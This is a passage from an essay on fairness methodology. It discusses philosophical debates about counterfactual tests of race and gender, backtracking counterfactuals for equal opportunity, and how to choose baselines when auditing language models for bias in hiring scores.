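Kohler-Hausmann doubts that each part of race keeps its effect when the others change. If race gets its meaning from how the parts fit together, changing the neighbourhood also changes what a name or a diploma signifies. Weinberger adds that the proposal doesn't explain why an experimenter picks one name over another. In his view, a name is evidence of race rather than part of it.

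The idea is still a good guide to reporting tests of language models. Command R+, for example, responded differently to labels than to names. A researcher can vary labels, names and dialects separately and in combination to check how far Kohler-Hausmann's doubt applies to a given model. If the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the cues don't act independently.

If an attribute is broken into parts, each part still needs its own baseline. Combining the parts into one figure for race also requires weights, and the metaphor offers no way to choose them.

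### Running the counterfactual backwards

All of these replies change something that stands for the category. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) takes a different approach. Loftus had also helped to develop counterfactual fairness, which moves people to a different group, but the newer method keeps each person in their own group and examines what else would have to be different for them to get a different result. This is called a backtracking counterfactual because it changes the starting conditions instead of the category.

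Their example is a company that offers a job to anyone who is either in the majority group or well qualified, so only minority applicants have to be well qualified. People can see that this rule is unfair without imagining the minority applicant as a member of the majority.

To apply the method, a researcher first separates what people can change from what they can't, and chooses a set of changeable features that represent opportunity. These might be qualifications. The researcher then works out which values of those features would go with each decision, given everything that stays fixed. A model gives an individual equal opportunity if, for every possible decision y\*,

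P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, this person's record) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*).

Here S\* stands for the person's qualifications in the imagined situation and Ŷ\* for the decision there. The left side describes the qualifications this person would have if the decision were y\*, and the right side describes the same for the whole population.

That right-hand side is a population average, so the baseline problem returns. Suppose qualifications follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, anyone above 0 counts as well qualified, and people could have ended up anywhere in that distribution. Among the imagined situations that lead to an offer, minority applicants have average qualifications of 0.80 and majority applicants have 0. The comparison with the population then depends on the size of the groups:

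| Share in the majority | Population average, given an offer | Minority compared with it | Majority compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | +0.53 | −0.27 |
| 80% | 0.09 | +0.71 | −0.09 |

The gap between the groups is still 0.80, as with every other method that uses a shared baseline. Bynum and colleagues also define versions that compare the groups with each other, which avoids the dependence on group size. They acknowledge that it is still an open question which baseline is fair for an individual when the method measures the effort a change would take.

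The choice of features is also a moral one. Bynum and colleagues simulated job applicants whose access to one qualification depended on their age group. When that qualification counted as part of opportunity, every model failed the test, even one that predicted at random and so favoured no group, because the groups' qualifications differed whatever the model predicted. Passing the test would require changing how people acquire the qualification, or deciding that the difference is acceptable and leaving the qualification out of the definition of opportunity.

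With a language model, a researcher could keep "woman" in the CV and vary the years of experience. Suppose that in the hiring example each extra year adds 0.01 to the score and the company interviews anyone who reaches 0.62. The woman then needs four more years to get an interview. That figure is easier to understand than a difference of 0.04, and the researcher finds it without relabelling her as a man. But needing four more years suggests unfair treatment only in comparison with the man, who needs no extra years.

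### Justified for a purpose or neutral in itself

A baseline can be justified for a purpose without being neutral in itself. The man's CV is a justified baseline for testing equal treatment, and the average is a justified baseline for dividing up a fixed number of interviews. A baseline that was neutral in itself would represent the absence of the attribute for every question, so everyone would have to use it.

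Some researchers use the word "neutral" in a way that suggests a social attribute has a value at which it is absent. Karvonen and Marks used it for the midpoint between two groups, and the persona-patching study used it for "a helpful assistant". Sundararajan and colleagues argued that most deep networks have natural baselines, but their main example was a black image. None of these works shows that gender or race has such a value.

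Most researchers who directly discuss the choice defend the weaker claim. Merrick and Taly choose the background sample to suit the question. Weinberger holds that whether a causal test of race makes sense depends on the question and the setting. Kasirzadeh and Smart are more sceptical, but they don't call for banning counterfactuals. They want developers to state what they take race to be and why, whom they consulted, which imagined situations they count as similar, what they lose by turning race into a variable, and whether their choices could do harm.

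Kohler-Hausmann denies that an experiment isolates the effect of race, but she accepts experiments that match applicants on credentials as evidence of discrimination. She thinks these experiments persuade people because of a moral conviction that applicants with those credentials deserve the same response. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that it both describes an action and judges it. On this account, a measured gap shows discrimination only if there is a reason the two applicants should have been treated alike.

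Weinberger replies that the law can't do without counterfactual tests. An employer may legally reject someone out of simple dislike, so a court needs a way to distinguish this from rejection because of race. A complaint of racial discrimination would be weaker if the employer would have treated the complainant the same had they been of another race.

The two positions differ less when the decision-maker is a language model. Under both, a researcher can swap "man" for "woman", report the gap of 0.04, and call it unfair because the two applicants deserve the same score. Neither position justifies treating the 0.65 for a CV with no stated gender as the score of an applicant without a gender.
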